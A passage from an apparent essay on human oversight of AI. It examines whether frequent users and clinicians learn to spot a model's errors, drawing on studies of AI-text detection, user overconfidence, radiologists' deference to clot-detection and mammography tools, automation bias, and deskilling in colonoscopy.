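| 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 12 |

Much of what the experts knew carried over from one model to the next. Only Expert 5 had used Claude before, yet three of the other four caught a larger share of its articles than of the previous model's. Expert 2's detection rate fell to 80% and false alarm rate rose to 30%, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. This expert relied more than the others on a mental list of typical AI words, and did not know which words Claude overuses.

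Expert 3 caught all of Claude's articles, but only 16.7% of those in a later batch by o1-pro, a new OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The model used contractions and casual words such as "just" and "actually", which Expert 3 took as signs of a human author. Expert 3 had not mentioned formality in the previous two batches, but mentioned it in two thirds of the explanations for the o1-pro batch. Nobody revealed the answers, so Expert 3 could not discover that casual writing was not a reliable sign of a human author. In the next batch, Expert 3 mentioned formality in 83% of explanations and caught none of the AI articles.

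The group's average confidence fell slightly with o1-pro, from 4.5 in the preceding batch to 4.2, so the experts had some sense that the task had become harder. Their majority vote remained almost as accurate because they looked for different clues and made different mistakes. Most overseers don't work in panels of five, so the individual experts' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 21% of the articles, are a better guide to what one person can do.

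All the models in the study are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with frequent users and the models of 2026. AI systems can still find differences between AI and human prose. When Russell and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to act as a detector, it caught at best 78% of the AI articles, with a false alarm rate of 11%. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra now detect AI prose about as well as commercial detectors. But Expert 3's results are a reason not to assume that a frequent user would notice the same differences.

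### Style and correctness

A teacher or an editor may need to know whether an AI wrote something, but an overseer usually knows already. An overseer needs to find the wrong outputs, which a model generally writes in the same style as the right ones.

In terms of odds, noticing a stylistic feature changes the probability that an output is wrong as follows:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{feature})}{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{feature})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{right})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{feature}\mid\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{feature}\mid\text{right})}$$

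If the model uses "crucial" as often in its correct answers as in its incorrect ones, the last fraction is 1 and the word doesn't help a reader judge whether an answer is correct. Someone could therefore have a d′ of 3.3 for recognising authorship and 0 for detecting errors.

Some features of AI writing help a reader both recognise its style and judge its correctness. When an AI article quotes an invented expert called Dr. Emily, the stock name is a mark of style and also a sign that the quotation is made up. An overseer who has learned to distrust such names has learned something useful about the model's errors. But Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, and they say that it was not an important clue for their readers. Their experiment therefore supports the idea that people can learn a model's habits by using it, but does not show whether they also learn to recognise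 its mistakes.

### Getting better answers out of a model

Experienced users may also get better work out of a model. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) uses conversations with Claude from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when they also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country. The longer-standing users were also more likely to refine their work with Claude over several turns and less likely to hand over a whole task.

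People may well have learned this by doing, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Early adopters may have been more technically skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Those departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 70%, for an average of 65%. If four fifths of the more successful group but only one fifth of the less successful group remain after six months, the remaining users average 68%, although nobody has improved. The analysis also measures time since sign-up, not how much anyone used Claude.

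Claude both took part in the conversations and graded them. When it gave a wrong answer because of a gap in its knowledge, the same gap could lead it to grade the conversation as a success. If the user also missed the error, it would not show up in the data.

Even if the gain is entirely due to learning, it need not mean that these users are better at spotting errors. The number of errors that get past a person is

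$$\text{missed errors} = \text{outputs} \times \text{share wrong} \times (1 - \text{hit rate})$$

Users can get a smaller share of wrong answers by giving clearer instructions, supplying background or avoiding tasks that the model does badly. Suppose that a new user gets 10 wrong answers in 100 and an experienced user gets 6, and that each notices half of them. The new user misses five errors and the experienced user misses three, even though they are equally good at spotting them. The experienced user's results are better, but they would not be if both users had to check the same 100 outputs.

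Many overseers judge a model's output without controlling its input. A radiologist cannot change a scan to get a better reading from the software, and a moderator does not choose which posts a classifier processes. Skill at eliciting good answers is most useful to people who write their own prompts, so a manager who picks overseers for their good results with a chatbot may be selecting for an ability the job doesn't use.

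### Confidence in answers produced with AI

People who could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones should also have a fair idea of how well they did with its help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately people judge their own performance when using AI. They gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test, with ChatGPT open beside each one. Participants had to consult it at least once per problem, and they rated their confidence in each answer.

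On average, participants solved 13.0 problems correctly but believed they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and an earlier sample of people without AI averaged 9.5. So ChatGPT helped considerably, but participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers. 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

Their confidence barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, averaging 82 out of 100 for the former and 77 for the latter. The researchers also calculated the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, known as the AUC, is 0.5 for someone with no insight and 1 for someone with perfect insight. The average was 0.62. If confidence follows a bell curve of equal width for right and wrong answers, then

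$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

which gives a d′ of about 0.4.

Using ChatGPT did not make people's view of it more accurate. Before working through 20 problems with it, participants guessed on average that it would solve 16.5 of them on its own. Afterwards, their average estimate was 17.7, further from the true value of 13.7. They had received no feedback on whether answers were correct. A few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, which distorts both averages, but the estimates also rose in groups that show no sign of such entries.

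People are poor judges of their own reasoning with or without AI, so AI is not to blame for the overconfidence. In a second experiment, the researchers added a group without AI and offered all 452 participants a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and people without it by 3.9. The AUC was also nearly the same, at 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without.

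People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly also overestimated their scores by more, in both experiments. The correlation was weak (about 0.2), so self-rated understanding accounts for only around 4% of the variation in overestimation. In the second experiment, these people's confidence was also a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. The ratings were self-reported, so the correlation may simply reflect that people who overrate their knowledge of AI overrate their test scores too. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people "interact fruitfully with AI systems".

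*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a newer experiment with 704 people, found no overconfidence. Participants predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average every group guessed too low. Those who had practised with AI underestimated by 0.5 questions and those who had practised without it by 0.9, but the differences between groups were not significant. Practice with AI also made no significant difference to how well participants' confidence matched their correctness. Whether people overestimate themselves seems to depend on the task. Neither study found that using AI makes people better at knowing when they are wrong.

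### A month of help with judging the news

Domain expertise also helps overseers catch errors, so it matters whether working with AI builds that expertise. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people over four weeks to test whether a chatbot could teach them to recognise false news (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*).

Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged whether four pairs of headlines and images were real or fake, then discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot could search the web and was instructed to argue for the right answer. Participants then judged the same four pairs again, followed by new ones on their own. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the pairs they had discussed. But accuracy on the new pairs was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

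Both figures come from judgements that people made immediately after using the chatbot, when they may have been tired or have got used to letting it do the work. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes the difference as a decline from before the study started. The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill. Accuracy on those fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no real change. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that people improved and only weak evidence that they lost skill, though there is separate evidence of such a loss among doctors.

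After chatbot use, accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks on fake items but barely changed on real ones. If people had only become more willing to believe everything, they should have got more of the real items right. They did not, which suggests they became worse at telling real items from fake ones, at least for as long as the effect of the session lasted.

Participants could not learn about the chatbot's own errors, because the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it got wrong. They did effectively receive the right answer to every item they discussed, but 12 items over a month, half of them fake, is very little practice. People did better on later fake items if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, so the way it taught may also have mattered. However, the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, and with so many comparisons a correlation of this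 size (0.29) could easily be chance.

Even so, many participants thought they had learned something. Eighteen of the 67 (27%) began as sceptics and became convinced over the month that the chatbot was helping them. One complained in the first session that it had not cited its sources, but in the last session credited it with teaching them to check several sources themselves. The accuracy figures are averages over all participants, so they don't show whether these 18 improved. But the group as a whole did not improve, so an overseer's own sense of progress is a poor substitute for a test with known answers.

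## Radiologists using one AI tool for five years

Most people in the experiments above had either little skill in the task or only minutes with the AI. Radiologists have years of training, and some hospitals have used an AI tool long enough to show what happens when its use becomes routine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an American hospital system that introduced a tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists at eight sites. The three largest sites began using the tool in August and September 2019, and the other five followed between July 2020 and July 2022. For 53,880 scans, the data include both the AI's verdict and the radiologist's.

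To find a clot, a radiologist looks through hundreds of cross-sections of the chest for dark gaps in blood vessels that dye has turned white. The AI analyses the same images and gives a yes or no. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. If it finds nothing, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. But radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the tool worked mainly as a second opinion.

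In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings, reporting no clot on scans it had flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they diagnosed one anyway in 2–3% of cases, and this rate barely changed over the five years.

### Learning or deference

Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned how good the tool was, or because they got used to going along with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both possibilities and don't choose between them. The rejection rate alone can't settle the matter, because it combines three quantities:

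$$\text{rejection rate} = w\,H + (1-w)\,F$$

Here *w* is the share of flags that are false, *H* is the share of false flags that radiologists reject, and *F* is the share of real clots that they reject. If radiologists learned to recognise real clots that they used to dismiss, *F* would fall and *H* would stay high. If they became more deferential, *H* would fall too, as in the earlier example of an overseer whose overrides declined. If the AI improved, *w* would fall, which could reduce rejections even if the radiologists didn't change.

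Assuming the AI and the patients stayed the same, radiologists accepted 18 more of every 100 flags in the second year than in the first. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the AI or the radiologists had been right when they disagreed in the first year, and studies at other hospitals have reached opposite conclusions.

At Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, specialists reviewed every disagreement between radiologists and a clot-detection AI in 32,501 scans. When only the AI had flagged a clot, the specialists sided with the radiologist 85.6% of the time (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). In contrast, *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI's output with the radiology reports of 3,316 patients. Experts re-read the 95 scans on which the two disagreed and found that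 radiologists had missed 60 clots, while the AI had raised only two false alarms.

If the first-year rejections were right as often as Northwell's, about 26 of every 30 rejected flags were false. Radiologists rejected only 12 of every 100 flags in the second year, so they must have accepted at least 14 more false flags per 100, and some patients may have taken blood thinners for clots they didn't have. If the first-year rejections were instead wrong as often as those in the second study, about 29 of every 30 rejected flags were real clots, and radiologists diagnosed at least 17 more real clots per 100 flags in the second year. Neither comparison is exact. At Northwell, for instance, radiologists and the AI agreed on about 94% of positive scans, so the few flags rejected there may have been more obviously false.

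Radiologists disagreed with the AI's negative findings at a steady rate, which is some evidence that they didn't generally become more deferential. Over the whole period, about 15% of the clots they diagnosed were on scans where the AI had found none. If they had started to rely on the grey mark instead of reading the scan, they should have found fewer of these. But a drop in the disagreement rate from 3% to 2% would be easy to overlook on a graph, even though it would mean catching a third fewer of these clots. The median radiologist's rate did fall steadily. Radiologists may also defer to a bright orange alert without becoming any less careful when there isn't one.

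To settle the question, specialists would need to read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's verdict or the original report. That would give estimates of *w*, *H* and *F*. The sample would have to include flags that radiologists accepted. Northwell's review covers only disagreements, so it misses any false flags among these. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have the AI's verdicts, the diagnoses in the radiologists' reports, records of when radiologists looked at an alert, and data on what later happened to patients, but no independent readings of this kind. Patients are assigned to radiologists more or less at random, and the researchers plan to use this to estimate the radiologists' diagnostic skill. Experimenters can also test for deference directly by giving doctors deliberately wrong suggestions.

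### What happened to the patients

Second scans offer little evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI had been right about the first, because few patients had one soon afterwards. Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients were scanned again within 30 days, and the published percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected an AI flag on the first scan in just 26 of them. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 17 of these patients, both found one in eight, and only the radiologist found one in the last patient.

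A new clot can form after the first scan, and a small one can dissolve, so these results don't mean the radiologists had been right about 17 patients and wrong about nine. Patients who need another scan so soon are also unlikely to be typical.

Treatment makes the other follow-up scans even harder to interpret. When the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second only 36% of the time. The other 64% may still have had clots at first, since blood thinners had up to a month to work before the second scan. In 26 of the 48 patients whom only the radiologist had diagnosed, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan. The radiologist could have been wrong about them, or the treatment could have worked.

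Death rates don't help much either. Most patients had no clot, so overall death rates are a very indirect measure of how well radiologists judged the AI's flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the AI's introduction. One-year mortality was nearly the same, at 11.7% before and 11.8% after, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, too large a difference to be chance. The AI may not have caused this increase, because the Covid-19 pandemic began during the rollout and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

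### Other reasons for the fall in rejections

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the tool's core function stayed the same during the study, but that its developer integrated it more closely with the radiologists' queue and image viewer. If this made it easier to see what had triggered an alert, radiologists might have recognised more real clots without learning anything about how the AI tends to behave. Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is a score enough?* that an update can also change what an AI's severity score means, and that radiologists' understanding of the scores will lag behind.

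The flags themselves may have changed, though the evidence is weak. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting 18 more of every 100 flags should have added about two diagnoses per 100 scans. Yet the researchers saw no discernible change in the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot. That share varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, enough to hide a two-point change.

The group of radiologists also changed. The hospital system used the tool for five years, but the average radiologist was active in the data for only 1.7 years after the AI arrived. The researchers also counted years from the first rollout in 2019, so the later years include sites and radiologists that were new to the tool.

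Many radiologists saw too few flags to learn much from them. The average radiologist read about ten of these scans a month and would have seen roughly 13 AI flags a year, of which about four would have led to a disagreement at the first-year rate. The 42 busiest radiologists read three quarters of the scans and would have seen about 105 flags each, compared with about 27 each for the next busiest group. Yet the two groups rejected almost the same share of flags, 16.3% and 16.6%. Both learning and deference should increase with use, so the similar rates suggest that something may have affected everyone at once, such as the new interface or pressure from the hospital. This comparison is rough because each group's figure combines early and late years.

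Rising workload might also have discouraged radiologists from contesting the AI. They read an average of 5.3 of these scans a month before its introduction and 10.4 afterwards. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues doubt that the radiologists were rushing, because the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours. But that time includes waiting for the scan and for a radiologist, so it is a poor measure of how long radiologists spent looking at the images. Rejection rates are better evidence against the workload explanation, because they did not differ significantly between day, evening and night shifts, or between weekdays and weekends. Radiologists may also have worried about legal liability if they rejected a flag and the patient turned out to have a clot.

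### Radiologists who kept disagreeing

After five years of using the AI, radiologists still differed in how often they rejected its flags. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Small numbers of flags exaggerate such extremes, since a radiologist who sees two flags in a year and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. The researchers suggest the later rise could mean that some radiologists regained their independence after initially deferring to the AI, but those at the 95th percentile may not have been the same people each year.

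Professional experience was not clearly related to how often radiologists rejected the AI tool's flags. Those who had left medical school at least 21 years earlier rejected 19.4%, and those with six to ten years' experience rejected 12.8%, but the difference may be due to chance. Women rejected 11.6% and men 18.0%, but without independent readings there is no way to know which group judged the flags better.

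The researchers also divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they moved the pointer over the image that had triggered an alert.

| Share of alerts inspected | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19.1% |
| 18% | 12.3% |
| 26% | 9.1% |
| 45% | 19.2% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the AI and relied on their own reading, while the last group examined its evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. They call the third group's behaviour a possible "sweet spot", but high agreement is desirable only if the AI was right. Disagreement may also have led to inspection, since a radiologist who has already found no clot on the scan has good reason to check what the AI flagged. The pointer is a crude measure of attention because radiologists can examine the suspicious area in the scan itself.

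### What radiologists say they have learned

Some radiologists are confident they know their tool's weaknesses. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had each used AI on chest X-rays daily for four years. One said that with use, "we learn where it often gets things wrong", and that she and her colleagues recheck those findings more carefully. The radiologists named recurring errors, such as mistaking nipple shadows, heart-monitor leads or bone for disease. Several said they read the X-ray first, then consult the AI and look again wherever it disagrees.

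Model-specific expertise would look like this, and the details make it credible that these radiologists had noticed real patterns. But the interviews did not test whether they were right about the AI's weaknesses or caught more errors as a result. The researchers also deliberately recruited experienced users, who may be more enthusiastic than average.

Self-reports are particularly unreliable for errors that people overlook. A radiologist sees a false mark on a nipple every time the AI makes one. But if she and the AI both miss a faint tumour, she may never find out, so she won't report that weakness. She might then move quickly through cases that need more care. Researchers could easily test these reports by asking radiologists to name the AI's weak spots and comparing their answers with its measured error rates. After four years of daily use, one interviewee still wanted to know how accurate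 the model was and what it was "good and not good at".

Radiologists who know where an AI tends to make errors may still not catch them. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA* found that a clot-detection AI made more errors in smaller, more distant blood vessels. That pattern is simple to learn, but small vessels are hard for radiologists too. In the *Retrospective batch analysis*, the smallest category of vessel accounted for 46 of the 60 clots that radiologists missed and 16 of the 23 that the AI missed.

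### Faster reading and fewer corrections

In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, a 2025 study led by Eun Kyoung Hong, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches, with an AI-drafted report for each X-ray. Their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

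Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) gives acceptance rates of 68.9% for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. A larger share of normal X-rays would therefore raise the overall acceptance rate, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because at those rates the share would have had to rise from about 12% to 47%.

The radiologists had probably become more willing to accept drafts, more familiar with the software, or both, but not necessarily better at finding errors. Radiologists can check drafts faster because they know where errors tend to occur or because they have stopped checking carefully. Attitude can also affect speed. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes another study of AI-drafted reports, in which one radiologist who remained sceptical throughout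 took longer with the drafts than without them.

According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, Hong's team noted that greater comfort with approving drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. They called for research on whether long-term use changes radiologists' threshold for accepting drafts. Such research would need to count the errors in the drafts that radiologists approved, and compare those radiologists' speed with that of colleagues who read the same X-rays without drafts.

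## Doctors given wrong advice by an AI

Hospital records could not show whether radiologists were right to reject fewer flags over five years. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using scans with a known diagnosis and choosing when the AI gives wrong advice. They can also test how much medical expertise protects doctors from wrong advice when they don't know where a particular model fails.

### How far experience protects

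Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating presented as an AI's, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
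|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

The suggestions may not explain the whole drop. The researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway. The ten correct suggestions at the start also made the AI look more accurate than it was. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get its first ten answers right only about 3% of the time, but one that is wrong 1% of the time would do so about 90% of the time. Overseers of a good model will therefore usually start with a similar impression.

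A newer experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, found a smaller effect. Radiologists who saw a wrong AI recommendation before reading the scan followed it in 36% of cases. When they read the scan first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 34% of cases. Committing to an answer first made little difference, as in the heart-sound trial. Showing them heat maps of the areas that influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. Even with these maps, the most experienced radiologists made a biased decision in about one in six cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

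General knowledge of AI doesn't reliably protect doctors from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which an AI's wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

### Cancers that the AI does not mark

An AI that searches for disease can also fail by marking nothing. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in the UK, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the tool had misread. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

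On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, or share of cancers found, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. The readers did better with the tool on the normal mammograms that it had falsely marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this improvement as a sign that readers are suitably sceptical of the tool's marks. But readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone for further tests, which could lower false recalls without any skill at spotting false marks. They recalled fewer of the cancers the tool missed (39%, down from 71%) as well as fewer of the normal cases it falsely marked (61%, down from 79%). Low scores on the tool's marks may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*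 shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when unaided. Only two did so when they saw the tool's three marks, which had scores of 10 to 35.

The eye-tracking suggests that readers searched a little less when the tool missed a cancer, fixing their gaze on 0.44 points per second compared with 0.47 unaided. This 6% drop is far smaller than the fall in sensitivity, so readers may sometimes have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the AI has marked the cancer but risks missing a cancer elsewhere.

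Taib and colleagues' readers had little previous experience with AI, so the experiment shows how experts perform with a model they barely know. They always read unaided first, which makes it harder to rule out that something other than the AI changed their results between the two rounds. The experiment does not measure the overall effect of AI on screening, because the AI's errors were so common in the test set. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. An AI can help readers find more cancers overall even if they miss more of the cancers that the AI misses.

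### Why missed findings teach less than false alarms

The Thai radiologists could name their AI's false marks, but someone reading mammograms may never find out about a tumour that she and the AI both missed. If she recalls a woman because of a false mark, further tests will usually show that the mark was wrong. When both miss a tumour, nobody orders a test, so the cancer may be found only when it causes symptoms or at the next screening, which in the UK is three years later. Even then, she won't learn from the miss unless somebody rechecks the old mammogram and tells her.

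She therefore learns mainly about the misses that she catches herself, which makes the AI look better than it is. Suppose that the AI misses a share *m* of all cancers, and that she finds a share *h* of those as well as every cancer that it marks. Among the cancers she knows about, the share that the AI appears to have missed is

$$\text{apparent miss rate} = \frac{m\,h}{1 - m + m\,h}$$

In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI's true miss rate, *m*, was 35%. A reader who found 71% of the missed cancers would see an apparent miss rate of 28%. If she later found only 39% of them, the apparent rate would fall to 17%. The AI would seem to have improved only because the reader had got worse at catching its errors. An overseer who judges a model by the errors she notices could therefore trust it more as she becomes less vigilant.

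Errors are easier to notice when they are frequent and visible. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 student and qualified radiographers with an AI that displayed heat maps and was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. The participants' trust fell during the study, although each saw only three examinations and nobody told them the right answers. They may have known enough to see that something was wrong. But few hospitals would use an AI that bad, and most physicians in the heart-sound trial did not notice an even steeper decline.

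In an editorial quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser warns that experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might not notice when a software update changes it. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its patients. Such a test would include the missed cancers that radiologists don't hear about.

### Whether experience predicts who benefits

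In a large experiment, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. The AI made some of them more accurate and others less. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit, even in combination.

The question covered AI tools in general, so the answers don't show whether long use of one particular model helps. The result also doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience helped when the advice was wrong, because this experiment measured the average benefit over all the AI's advice, good and bad. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it, but did not gain reliably more or less from it. The AI's accuracy mattered more, and it helped more when its errors were smaller.

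The weakest radiologists seemed to gain the most from AI when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but not when they used separate X-rays for the two measurements. A radiologist who happens to misjudge an X-ray the first time will probably do better the second time, with or without AI. A hospital that tests its overseers before and after a year of routine use could make the same mistake, because the people with the lowest scores at first will tend to improve even if they have learned nothing.

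### Rejecting good advice

Doctors can also trust an AI too little. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, had eight radiologists look for prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans. Each radiologist gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The radiologists were right on 63% of scans by themselves, and the AI was right on 69%. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer about four times out of five. Their final answers were right on 66% of scans, so they would have done better by copying the AI.

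At least a month later, the researchers showed each radiologist how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been, and how often changing their answer had helped. The radiologists then read 100 scans, this time seeing the AI's answer from the start. They agreed with it 78% of the time, up from 76%. But on the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, their accuracy did not change significantly (64.7%, compared with 65.7% the first time). When they overruled the AI in the second round, they were right only 35% of the time.

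Unsurprisingly, this feedback did not make the radiologists more accurate. A summary score may lead a doctor to accept more of an AI's advice, but it does not show which scans the AI gets wrong. Li and Steyvers's participants, by contrast, had seen the result of every trial. Chen and colleagues introduced the summary and the earlier AI advice together, so either could explain the slight rise in agreement. Their study had only eight radiologists, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

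In UK breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and doctors acting as arbitrators settle disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google, using past mammograms from about 45,600 women. Twenty-two specialists, only one of whom had used AI before, arbitrated in pairs. They first watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 practice cases that showed both the AI's decision and the correct one.

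The AI had recalled 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the pairs correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them (74%). They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer. For 80 of these women, the original screening had missed the cancer, and doctors diagnosed it later. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of such late-diagnosed cancers. After arbitration, only about 8% were still flagged, not much more than the 6% with two human readers. Arbitration had removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

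Some of those 93 decisions were reasonable, because the AI had marked only the wrong place for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location the researchers knew. Overall, the pairs were right in 96% of the cases where they overruled an AI recall, so a hospital that checked only the share of overrides that were correct would see little reason for concern.

Of the 21 specialists who answered a question about where the AI was unreliable, 12 said it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits), and 12 mentioned women with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not take into account. Both complaints appear to be mostly about false alarms, the errors that readers can see most easily. The survey also suggested that training could help readers know when to trust the AI. Warren and colleagues propose giving readers feedback that compares the AI's predictions with actual cancer outcomes, but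 they did not test this. Everyone in the experiment had studied the practice cases, so it can't show how much those cases helped.

### Whether using AI weakens clinical skill

Routine use of an AI might also erode the expertise that doctors need to catch its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI to mark suspected growths. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

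The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who grew used to the AI became less focused and motivated without it.

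The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. The fall was largest at the centres with the highest initial detection rates, and those rates may have been high partly by chance.

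The results of examinations with AI also complicate the explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials suggest that such AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so something, such as a change in the patients or the workload, may have lowered detection in all the examinations, with or without AI. Reduced vigilance could also have carried over to examinations with AI.

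Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues make this point when they argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain the result. If AI did cause the fall, a lapse in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when an AI takes over some of the searching. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply that they designed their study to generate hypotheses, and call for rigorous trials.

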